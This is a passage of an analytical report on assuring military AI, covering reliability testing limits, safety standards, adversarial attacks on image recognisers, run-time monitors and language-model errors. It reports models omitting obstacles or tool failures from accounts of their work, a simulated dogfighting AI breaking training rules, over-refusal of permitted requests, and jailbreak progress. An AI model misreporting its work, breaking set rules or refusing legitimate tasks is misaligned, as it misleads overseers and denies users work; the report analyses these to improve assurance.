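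Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They show that if a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The same formula works for trials instead of hours, so a system that recommends targets and has made no errors in 3,000 trials has a 75% chance of getting the next 1,000 right. Much higher confidence requires evidence other than the test, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar products.

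Testing can still be useful for military AI, where the necessary failure rates are often less extreme. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on advanced technology, while protection from the system's own faults favours simple designs. For example, commanders of a base under drone attack might reasonably accept a failure rate that would be too high for an airline.

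Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 months. A target recommender receives far fewer inputs than a flight computer, which handles ten or more a second, so the number of trials is a smaller obstacle for the recommender. Butler and Finelli add that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

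Cheaper computing has since made long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that more of the doubt now lies in the simulator and the method of checking the software's answers. They also reject the idea, attributed to them by other writers, that no software can ever be shown to have a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A nuclear protection system may contain only a few lines of code, whereas an air traffic control network is far more complicated.

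### How aviation and nuclear power respond

Civil aviation does not assign error probabilities to software. DO-178B, the software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined, states that the available methods do not give probabilities that deserve enough confidence, so it relies on good engineering practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this inadequate, because aircraft still have to meet a very low failure rate and nobody has shown that the recommended practices achieve it.

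According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers argue that aviation is right to certify software without proof of very low failure rates, because nobody can provide it. Others want better practices but also oppose putting a probability on design faults, because they think it invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already judging which would prevent more accidents, and should do so openly. Their reasoning is right, but if an official uses a false probability to approve a weapon, it can do more harm than admitting that the probability is unknown. IEC 61508, a safety standard used across industry, takes a middle course. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, strongly for the most critical systems, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability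 that way.

Aviation's practices depend partly on designs changing slowly. Engineers trust a new design more if it is simple and differs little from one that has worked for years. A new frontier model is not simple, and its developer may change nearly all of its learned parameters at once. If commercial AI developers copied aviation's paperwork without its slow pace of change, the paperwork would be much less credible.

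Under British nuclear industry guidelines in the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, they had to get it from a separate mechanism. For aircraft, Johnson and Butler recommend in *Design for Validation* that systems have few interacting parts from the start, so that engineers can analyse them.

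This approach suits military AI well. Testers need strong evidence that a language model is reliable if a weapon depends on it to avoid hospitals. If separate software blocks every strike on a mapped hospital, they can concentrate on that much simpler program, the accuracy of the map, and hospitals the map omits.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the effort required

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, covers hazards from AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Like DO-178B, it does not assign a failure probability to software. The standard's explanation, quoted by LDRA, which sells software testing tools, is that engineers usually write software for one application and cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware.

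The standard instead bases the required work on how bad the worst accident could be and how much control the software has over it. Each combination of the two gives an index from 1 to 5, and a lower number requires more work.

| The software's degree of control | Catastrophic harm, such as death | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
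| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: a person or another system must complete the action, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it gives people information for a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 it only has to run safety tests, and at index 5 it doesn't have to do any safety work once an engineer has confirmed the classification.

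A document summariser can fall into more than one class. If it shortens travel policies, it has no safety impact and gets index 5. If an analyst uses it to summarise reports on a suspected missile site, it influences a decision that could kill people and gets index 3. Similarly, a chatbot that millions of people can use for anything has no single index. The Department should therefore classify each use of a piece of software.

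A target recommender belongs in the "catastrophic" column, because a wrong recommendation could lead to unintended deaths. Its degree of control is open to argument:

- A developer could call it influential, since an officer makes the decision. That gives index 3.
- If officers treat its output as critical information and several independent safeguards stand between it and the weapon, "redundant" is a better description. That gives index 2.
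- If the officer's approval is the only safeguard, the recommender looks more like a semi-autonomous system. That gives index 1, and so would a system whose officers approve nearly everything within seconds.

The amount of safety work depends on how well human approval works, which the team may not have measured when it chooses the index. The developer saves money by assuming that approval works. A careful programme would start at index 1 and move to a higher number only after tests show that officers and other safeguards catch errors.

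Index 1 is also a poor fit for modern AI. Reading the code of a conventional fire-control program can reveal what it will do, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and the code that multiplies them shows almost nothing about which vehicles the model will confuse. If a team cannot complete the work for index 1, the standard requires the team to record the risk as high, and an official must then decide whether to accept that risk. The team can instead add safeguards that give the model less control, which will often be the better choice.

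### A safety case for the recommender

An index specifies how much work a team should do, while a safety case is meant to show whether the results justify using the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked contractors for a similar document, called a software reliability case, to justify the software they deliver.

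A case for a recommender that looks for missile launchers might contain the following parts. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 1 recommendation in 1,000 leads an officer to approve the wrong object |
| Context | One version of the model, over open desert, in daylight, with at most 40 recommendations an hour for each officer |
| Argument | The software is wrong in 1 recommendation in 50, and officers reject 19 of every 20 wrong ones |
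| Evidence | Field trials of the software, and exercises in which testers hide wrong targets among the right ones |
| Assumptions | Officers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, and the enemy has no decoys that the testers have not tried |
| Expiry | The case lapses when the model, sensor, terrain or workload changes |

The argument multiplies 1/50 by 1/20 to reach 1 in 1,000. That calculation is valid only if the assumption about officers' mistakes holds, which it probably does not. A blurred picture that misleads the software may mislead the officer too. If officers reject only half of the wrong recommendations, 1 in 100 of all recommendations will lead to a wrong approval, ten times the claimed rate.

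Setting out the case this way makes its weak point easy to find and suggests a remedy. Testers could put about 3,000 recommendations through the software and the officers together, and count the wrong approvals directly. At 40 an hour, this would take 75 hours of officers' time. A single wrong approval would raise the requirement to about 4,740 recommendations, or roughly 119 hours. Either is a short time to spend testing a system that proposes lethal strikes, although the officers would have to work under realistic pressure, with no hint of which targets were false.

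The team that writes a safety case usually wants to field the system and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Someone outside the programme, independent enough to report unwelcome findings, should therefore look for reasons the claim could be false.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

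Its first guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it during training, and monitoring it. The Indian Express reports that they recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and storing records of agents' actions so that no one can alter them. An auditor could test these controls. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, so a military customer could not rely on them to show how often the finished model makes mistakes.

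OpenAI went further on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release to customers. OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration only seven weeks earlier, so the new documents probably fall short of aviation's standard. The review before release is still useful because it covers safeguards as well as models. But a review of a public product would provide little evidence about targeting errors on a secret network, so the Department would need a separate case for that use, with evidence from its own data and officers.

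## Controls on image recognition and autonomous vehicles

A safety case is easier to write for AI with one fixed job, such as labelling vehicles in pictures or flying an aircraft, than for a general-purpose model. Engineers can make an aircraft obey some limits, such as a minimum altitude, whatever its AI does. They have no control as strong for image recognition, where they can measure many errors before use but cannot guarantee that the labels will be right on a battlefield.

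### When conditions change

An image recogniser learns some patterns that have little to do with the objects in its training pictures. If most of the pictures of missile launchers show them on sand, the software may partly rely on the sand and do worse on launchers in a forest. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which software is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Snow, a new camera or a different viewing angle can cause it without any action by an enemy.

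In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an intelligence official in the US Air Force, described an experimental targeting program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the program received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. An officer who checked only the low-confidence labels would have missed most of the errors.

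Much smaller differences also reduce accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for a standard set of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing image-recognition models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original test set.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on more varied pictures, including deliberately blurred or darkened ones. They can also measure accuracy separately for each kind of terrain, weather and sensor, and restrict use to the conditions in which the software did well. OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA BAA*, a repost of a DARPA research notice, describes significant work on this kind of natural degradation. But developers cannot train for, or measure accuracy in, conditions that nobody anticipated.

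### Pictures made to fool the software

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the software get it wrong. An attacker who has a copy of the recogniser can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score for each label, then nudge every pixel in the direction that favours the wrong label. Each nudge may be too small to see, but a picture has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up.

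Attackers can also alter the object itself. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a stop sign with visible alterations. A person would still read the sign correctly, but a self-driving car's software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A military equivalent would be a painted pattern that makes software classify a launcher as a lorry.

Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, because an example that fools one recogniser often fools another. DARPA's *GARD* notes that attacks need less and less knowledge of the target system and are increasingly strong against defences. Attackers can also use poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) or extraction (copying a model by sending it many inputs and recording its answers).

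### What GARD produced

DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 to develop defences against many kinds of attack. Defences at the time dealt with particular attacks their designers had chosen in advance.

The clearest public results of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a test bed in which researchers can test a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the experiment. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD developed further. In March 2024 a senior official said that DARPA had passed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

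These tools let the Department demand repeatable evidence from a vendor, but a good score against known attacks is only a starting point. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them, although the inventors had tested every defence and reported that it worked. An enemy would also design its attack for the defence it faces, so a vendor's test should include people who know how the defence works and have time to try to break it.

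### What SABER has published

GARD's successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test how well such attacks work on military equipment in the field. Researchers have mostly tested them in simulation or in controlled physical settings. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA also reports SABER's manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that no well-developed capability exists for assessing systems already in use.

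SABER will build a red team for this work. The programme starts with four months of planning. A nine-month stage follows, with four exercises to set baselines for attackers and defenders, and repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026).

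According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the test ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and the test drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider how its attacks affect more than one of these sensors. This makes the test fairer to the defence, because a printed pattern that fools a colour camera does not hide an engine's heat from a thermal camera. DARPA will also vary how much the red team knows about the system, which should show how much secrecy protects it.

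SABER does not appear to have published any attack success rates by early December 2026. The attacks may be difficult in the field, where dust, distance and a moving camera can disrupt a carefully designed pattern as well as reduce a recogniser's accuracy. But the Department made Maven widely available before its own research agency could say how easily an enemy might fool Maven's image recognition.

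### A guarantee against small changes

Red teams can only report on attacks that someone has tried. A mathematical certificate covers every possible attack within a defined set, including those that nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the best-known kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The typical size of the noise is σ, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness.
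2. Run the recogniser on every copy and count the labels.
3. Give the most common label as the answer. Call its probability among noisy copies *pA*, and the probability of the runner-up *pB*.

No change to the original picture smaller than *R* can then alter the answer, where

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new copies could equally have come from the old distribution, so the votes cannot shift by much, and a label that is far enough ahead must still win.

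Suppose σ is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values. A colour image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values. If an attacker covers 2% of the pixels, a square of about 32 by 32, with a sticker that changes each value by 0.5, about 3,010 values change. The size of the change is √(3,010 × 0.25), or about 27, which is more than 40 times the guaranteed distance. Even changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colours gives a change of 0.87, which is outside the guarantee.

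Adding enough noise to reach a guarantee of 27 would destroy the picture. With the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 21, on a scale where the whole range from dark to bright is 1. More certainty about the label helps only a little. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. With those settings and σ at 0.5, *R* would be only about 1.9 even if every copy received the same label. A computer that processed 1,000 copies a second would need 100 seconds to certify one picture, which is far too long for a drone in flight.

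The certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the recogniser labels a bus as a launcher in 90% of the noisy copies, the formula guarantees that it will make the same mistake when someone changes the picture slightly.

### Certified robustness by 2026

In the first results, Cohen and colleagues could certify the right label for 49% of test photographs against changes of up to 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by removing the noise from each copy before passing it to the recogniser.

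*PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, deals with stickers directly by covering different parts of a picture in turn and checking whether the label stays the same. If one of the covers hides the whole sticker, the software classifies the picture using only unaltered pixels. On the same kind of photographs, the method certified the right label for 62% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, wherever the attacker put it. It can therefore protect against the sticker that randomized smoothing could not, but only if the attacker uses a single patch no larger than expected.

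Work published since then, including in 2025 and 2026, seems to have improved these scores more than it has widened the range of changes they cover. Military camouflage can cover a whole vehicle, and netting or a decoy changes the object's shape. No such certificate covers those methods, and no armed force appears to have published one for a recogniser it uses. A rate of 71% would also be far too low for approving strikes, even if the guarantee covered every change that mattered. Certified robustness is therefore at about level 3 or 4 on the readiness scale for this purpose. The mathematics is sound and the method has worked in laboratory tests, but nobody has shown that the guarantee covers the changes an adversary would make.

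### Run-time assurance step by step

Vehicle engineers have an advantage over developers of image recognition. They can often prevent the accident without making the AI reliable. Run-time assurance does this with a simple, verified monitor that takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit. On an aircraft it works as follows:

1. The complex controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.
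2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and direction many times a second, and calculates whether the aircraft could still recover if the backup took over now.
3. The switching condition states how little room for recovery may remain. When the aircraft reaches that point, the monitor disconnects the complex controller.
4. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Engineers have analysed and tested it for every state in which it might have to start.

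Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 150 metres above the ground and is descending at 200 metres a second. The backup needs half a second to respond, during which the aircraft drops 100 metres. If it then slows the descent by 40 metres a second every second, the aircraft drops another 200²/(2 × 40), or 500 metres, before it stops descending. The monitor must switch to the backup at 750 metres. If the altitude reading may be wrong by 30 metres, the engineers should raise the threshold to 780 metres.

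This calculation does not depend on how the neural network works, so the limit will hold after any retraining as long as the monitor and backup stay the same, the sensors are accurate and the aircraft can still perform the manoeuvre. ASTM International has had a technical standard for this arrangement on aircraft since 2017.

The margin at which the monitor switches is difficult to choose. Switching too early prevents low flying that the mission needs, and pilots may turn the monitor off, but if it switches too late, an error of a few metres can cause a crash.

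### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that if a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last moment to avoid interfering with ordinary low flying, and the pilot can override it. Air Combat Command lists a matching requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

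A student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a high-speed turn, and his F-16 headed for the ground. The system levelled the wings and started a climb, and the student woke and completed the recovery. In Alaska, the system saved an upside-down F-22, which was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

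Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, says it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are probably old. Lockheed Martin's account describes fitting the system to the F-35 in June 2019 as a future plan. Yet in December 2026 the head of its Israeli business still put the figures at "at least" 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)).

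Even the lower count is better evidence than exists for most military AI, because each save was a real emergency. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of times it took over unnecessarily. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

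Auto GCAS took a long time to mature, with nearly three decades of research. Flight tests on the chosen aircraft began in 2009, five years before the system entered service. Fitting it to other aircraft can also be slow. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the work may not be complete until 2028. The pilot who disappeared had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. Auto GCAS might not have saved him if the same fault had affected the data it needs.

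The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler jamming aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Few controls on military AI have spread this way from one type of aircraft to others after years of use. Auto GCAS is at level 9 of the readiness scale for preventing crewed fighters from crashing into the ground.

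### Neural networks flying the X-62A

The Air Force has also let neural networks fly a fighter, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified decades ago to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Because the imitation could go wrong, they added automatic trips, also suitable for neural networks, that disconnect the experimental controls and restore the normal ones when the aircraft reaches certain limits.

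From December 2022, a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution used the X-62A aircraft to test controllers that had learned to dogfight in simulation. By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the last tests, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to the programme, the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights.

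The tests showed that learned controllers could fly a real fighter through difficult manoeuvres while following training rules, and that engineers could change the controllers quickly between flights. In a 2020 simulation, by contrast, the winning program beat a human pilot partly by using head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid. A minimum distance between aircraft is easy to write as a number, so developers could train for it and monitors could check it.

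Twenty-one flights are still very few. Even if no pilot had needed to take over, the rule of three would show only that takeovers are needed on fewer than about one flight in seven. The safety pilots were also a backup that an uncrewed aircraft does not have.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The General Atomics version, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025. The Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* lists airworthiness, autonomous flight and mission system integration among the areas that prototype testing will cover.

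A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 at a company airport in California. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026) reported that no one was hurt and that General Atomics paused all flight tests. The company traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says that the company corrected the software and had resumed flights by 21 May, after a joint review with the Air Force.

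Any autopilot might have this sort of fault, which did not involve target selection or learned tactics. It matters for run-time assurance because a backup also relies on a description of the aircraft. If the monitor and the autopilot use the same wrong aircraft weight, the monitor will misjudge how much height the recovery needs, and the backup may fail along with the system it is meant to replace. A safer design would give the monitor its own measurements.

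The crash also gives some support to the Department's case for learning from tests. It happened where nobody was underneath, and the engineers found a cause and took about six weeks to correct it.

Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017, makes the competing YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that one fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target while people kept control over the weapon's release, and calls this a sign of the programme's maturity. The test is evidence that the aircraft can launch a missile, but because the target was simulated, it provides almost no evidence that the software can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

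Other Anduril products had problems in 2025. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of its uncrewed fighter before a planned test flight in August, and an interceptor drone crashed that month and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Two of its Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises reports of these incidents, Ukrainian troops also found that the company's Ghost drone worked poorly when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Jamming can also stop a monitor from enforcing a boundary on a map, because the monitor cannot locate the vehicle without another way to navigate.

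### The boats that stopped

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside reported that more than a dozen boats stopped.

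In an unusually harsh follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and described continuous safety violations, according to the article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

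Anduril replied in a blog post that it does fail "a lot", but called the failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. It said the reports lacked context and clearly came from competitors. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor, "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry." A company spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

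A developer can reasonably expect failures in testing, and the competitors may well have had a motive to publicise these, but neither point addresses the sailors' complaint. The sailors had no product to sell, and they complained about safety practices as well as software. Flight hours do not show how many tests Anduril ran, under what conditions, or how many ended in an unplanned stop or a loss of control. Anduril could answer the complaint better by publishing that information.

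Stopping is a common backup when a vehicle receives instructions it cannot use, and it may have kept the boats from going somewhere worse. But a stationary boat is safe only if other boats can avoid it. In a separate Navy test off California in 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck while officials were trying to correct a software fault. The two boats came from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In another incident, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

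A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software, according to Reuters reporting carried by TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. The Department then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product. When several companies supply the parts, someone has to verify the backup on the complete boat and among other boats, because a manoeuvre that is safe for one boat may endanger another.

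### Why "lawful target" is different

A limit suits run-time assurance if the monitor can measure how close the system is to breaking it, and if a safe alternative is available in time. Some limits on weapons meet both conditions:

| Limit | What the monitor has to know | Backup | Can engineers enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay above a minimum altitude | Position, speed and height of the terrain | Climb | Yes |
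| Stay within an area | Position | Turn back | Yes, while navigation works |
| Do not strike mapped hospitals | The target's coordinates and an accurate map | Hold fire | Yes, for hospitals on the map |
| Attack only tanks | What the object is | Hold fire | Only as reliably as software can recognise a tank |
| Attack only lawful targets | What the object is, who is nearby, and what the attack would achieve | Hold fire | No |

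For the last two limits, the hard part is knowing when to hold fire, since holding fire is usually easy. An altimeter can measure an aircraft's height regardless of how the neural network flying it works. But no instrument measures whether an object is a tank, so the monitor would need its own image recogniser. That recogniser might make the same mistakes as the first, and engineers could not verify it the way they verify a few lines of arithmetic.

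Lawfulness is harder still to judge, because even a perfect picture may not settle it. The law allows an attack on a retreating soldier but not on a surrendering one. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Conscientious commanders can reach different answers from the same facts, so engineers have no agreed threshold at which the monitor should switch.

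A cautious designer could make the monitor block firing whenever its confidence was low. This is a good rule for a strike that can wait, although it would reject many lawful targets. But waiting could kill the crew of a ship under missile attack. Designers of defensive weapons therefore use measurable signs of a threat, such as an object's speed and direction. These signs do not establish what the object is and can be wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

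Engineers can still use enforceable limits to make the recognition task easier. They could confine a drone to ten square kilometres of open sea for one hour and let it attack only vessels longer than 100 metres. The limits on area and time would keep it away from towns and leave its software far fewer kinds of object to confuse. A ferry or a hospital ship could be longer than 100 metres, so the commander would first have to find out which ships were there and whether others could arrive within the hour.

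## Controls on language models and AI agents

A monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude because instruments measure height, but no instrument can measure whether a summary of twelve intelligence reports is fair or whether an agent has done only what its user wanted. Developers of language models therefore rely mainly on training, classifiers and limits on what a model can access. In tests from 2025 and 2026, training and classifiers improved quickly but still failed too often to be the only protection against serious harm. Access limits are more dependable because they still work when the model makes a mistake.

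### How often language models are wrong

HalluLens, a test from April 2025 that critics of military AI still quote, is a poor guide to what Maven's users see today. The models it tested are now several generations old, and they had to answer short factual questions from memory, whereas an analyst's tool normally gives the model documents to work from. Kane and Chaudhry cite its results, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of the questions and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time.

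Newer results come mostly from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards for the model that OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI tested Astra on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use. An officer could therefore use the test to compare the two models, but not to estimate how many false statements to expect in a day's summaries.

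The choice of test cases may also favour the newer model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are unrelated. The first model would score zero on a test made only of its own errors, and the second would score about 95%, although the two are equally reliable. OpenAI built its test from conversations with earlier models. If Sol was one of those models, part of Astra's lead comes from this effect.

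Medicine has a better test, HealthBench Professional, which scores a model's answers to clinicians' requests against detailed criteria. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and Sol 60.5, after an adjustment for answer length. The best models therefore still miss much of what the criteria require, though the score does not measure the share of their statements that were true. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on 22 September because it had set up the test wrongly. No comparable public test seems to exist for summaries of intelligence reports.

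Such a test should count errors per document as well as per statement. If a summary contains 50 statements and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 5%. An analyst who reads 20 such summaries a day would still see at least one false statement on about 63% of days.

It should also count omissions, which are harder for a reader to notice because nothing on the page is false. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A staff officer who asks an agent whether a supply route is open needs to know if the agent could not check one of the bridges.

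Ordinary software can catch some of these errors without relying on the model. It can reject a quotation that does not appear word for word in the stored report, or a grid reference that appears in none of the sources. It can also display a warning when a database fails to respond, because the program that runs the search detects the failure directly. Models do not always disclose such failures. When OpenAI tested whether models would disclose that a search tool was not working, Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. None of these software checks would catch a fair quotation used to support the wrong conclusion, or a report that the model ignored.

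### Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones

A model trained to refuse forbidden requests can, like a classifier, let a forbidden request through or block a permitted one. Permitted requests greatly outnumber forbidden ones, so even if the model wrongly blocks only a small share of them, these errors can make up most of its refusals.

Suppose analysts send 200,000 requests a day, of which 20 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones will flag 19 forbidden and about 1,000 permitted requests, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. If the developer raises the threshold until the classifier wrongly flags only 0.05% of permitted requests, false alarms fall to about 100 a day, but the classifier might catch only 14 of the 20 forbidden requests.

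Wrong refusals are more common in military work, because its ordinary vocabulary is what public classifiers are built to flag. Bomb disposal teams ask how detonators work, and network defenders ask how an intruder would break in. If a classifier wrongly blocks one in ten permitted requests about weapons, and these make up 1% of the permitted requests to a public chatbot, it will block 1 permitted request in 1,000. If they make up 40% of a targeting staff's permitted requests, it will block 1 in 25. Each refusal also does more harm, because a bomb disposal officer may have only minutes to find the answer elsewhere.

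OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. The result shows that developers can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. However, the test requests resembled difficult ones from OpenAI's ordinary users, so they don't measure how often Astra would refuse a lawful request from a targeting staff.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, have also become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations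 of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Several hours of expert work will discourage most amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service can easily supply it. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may no longer need much skilled labour.

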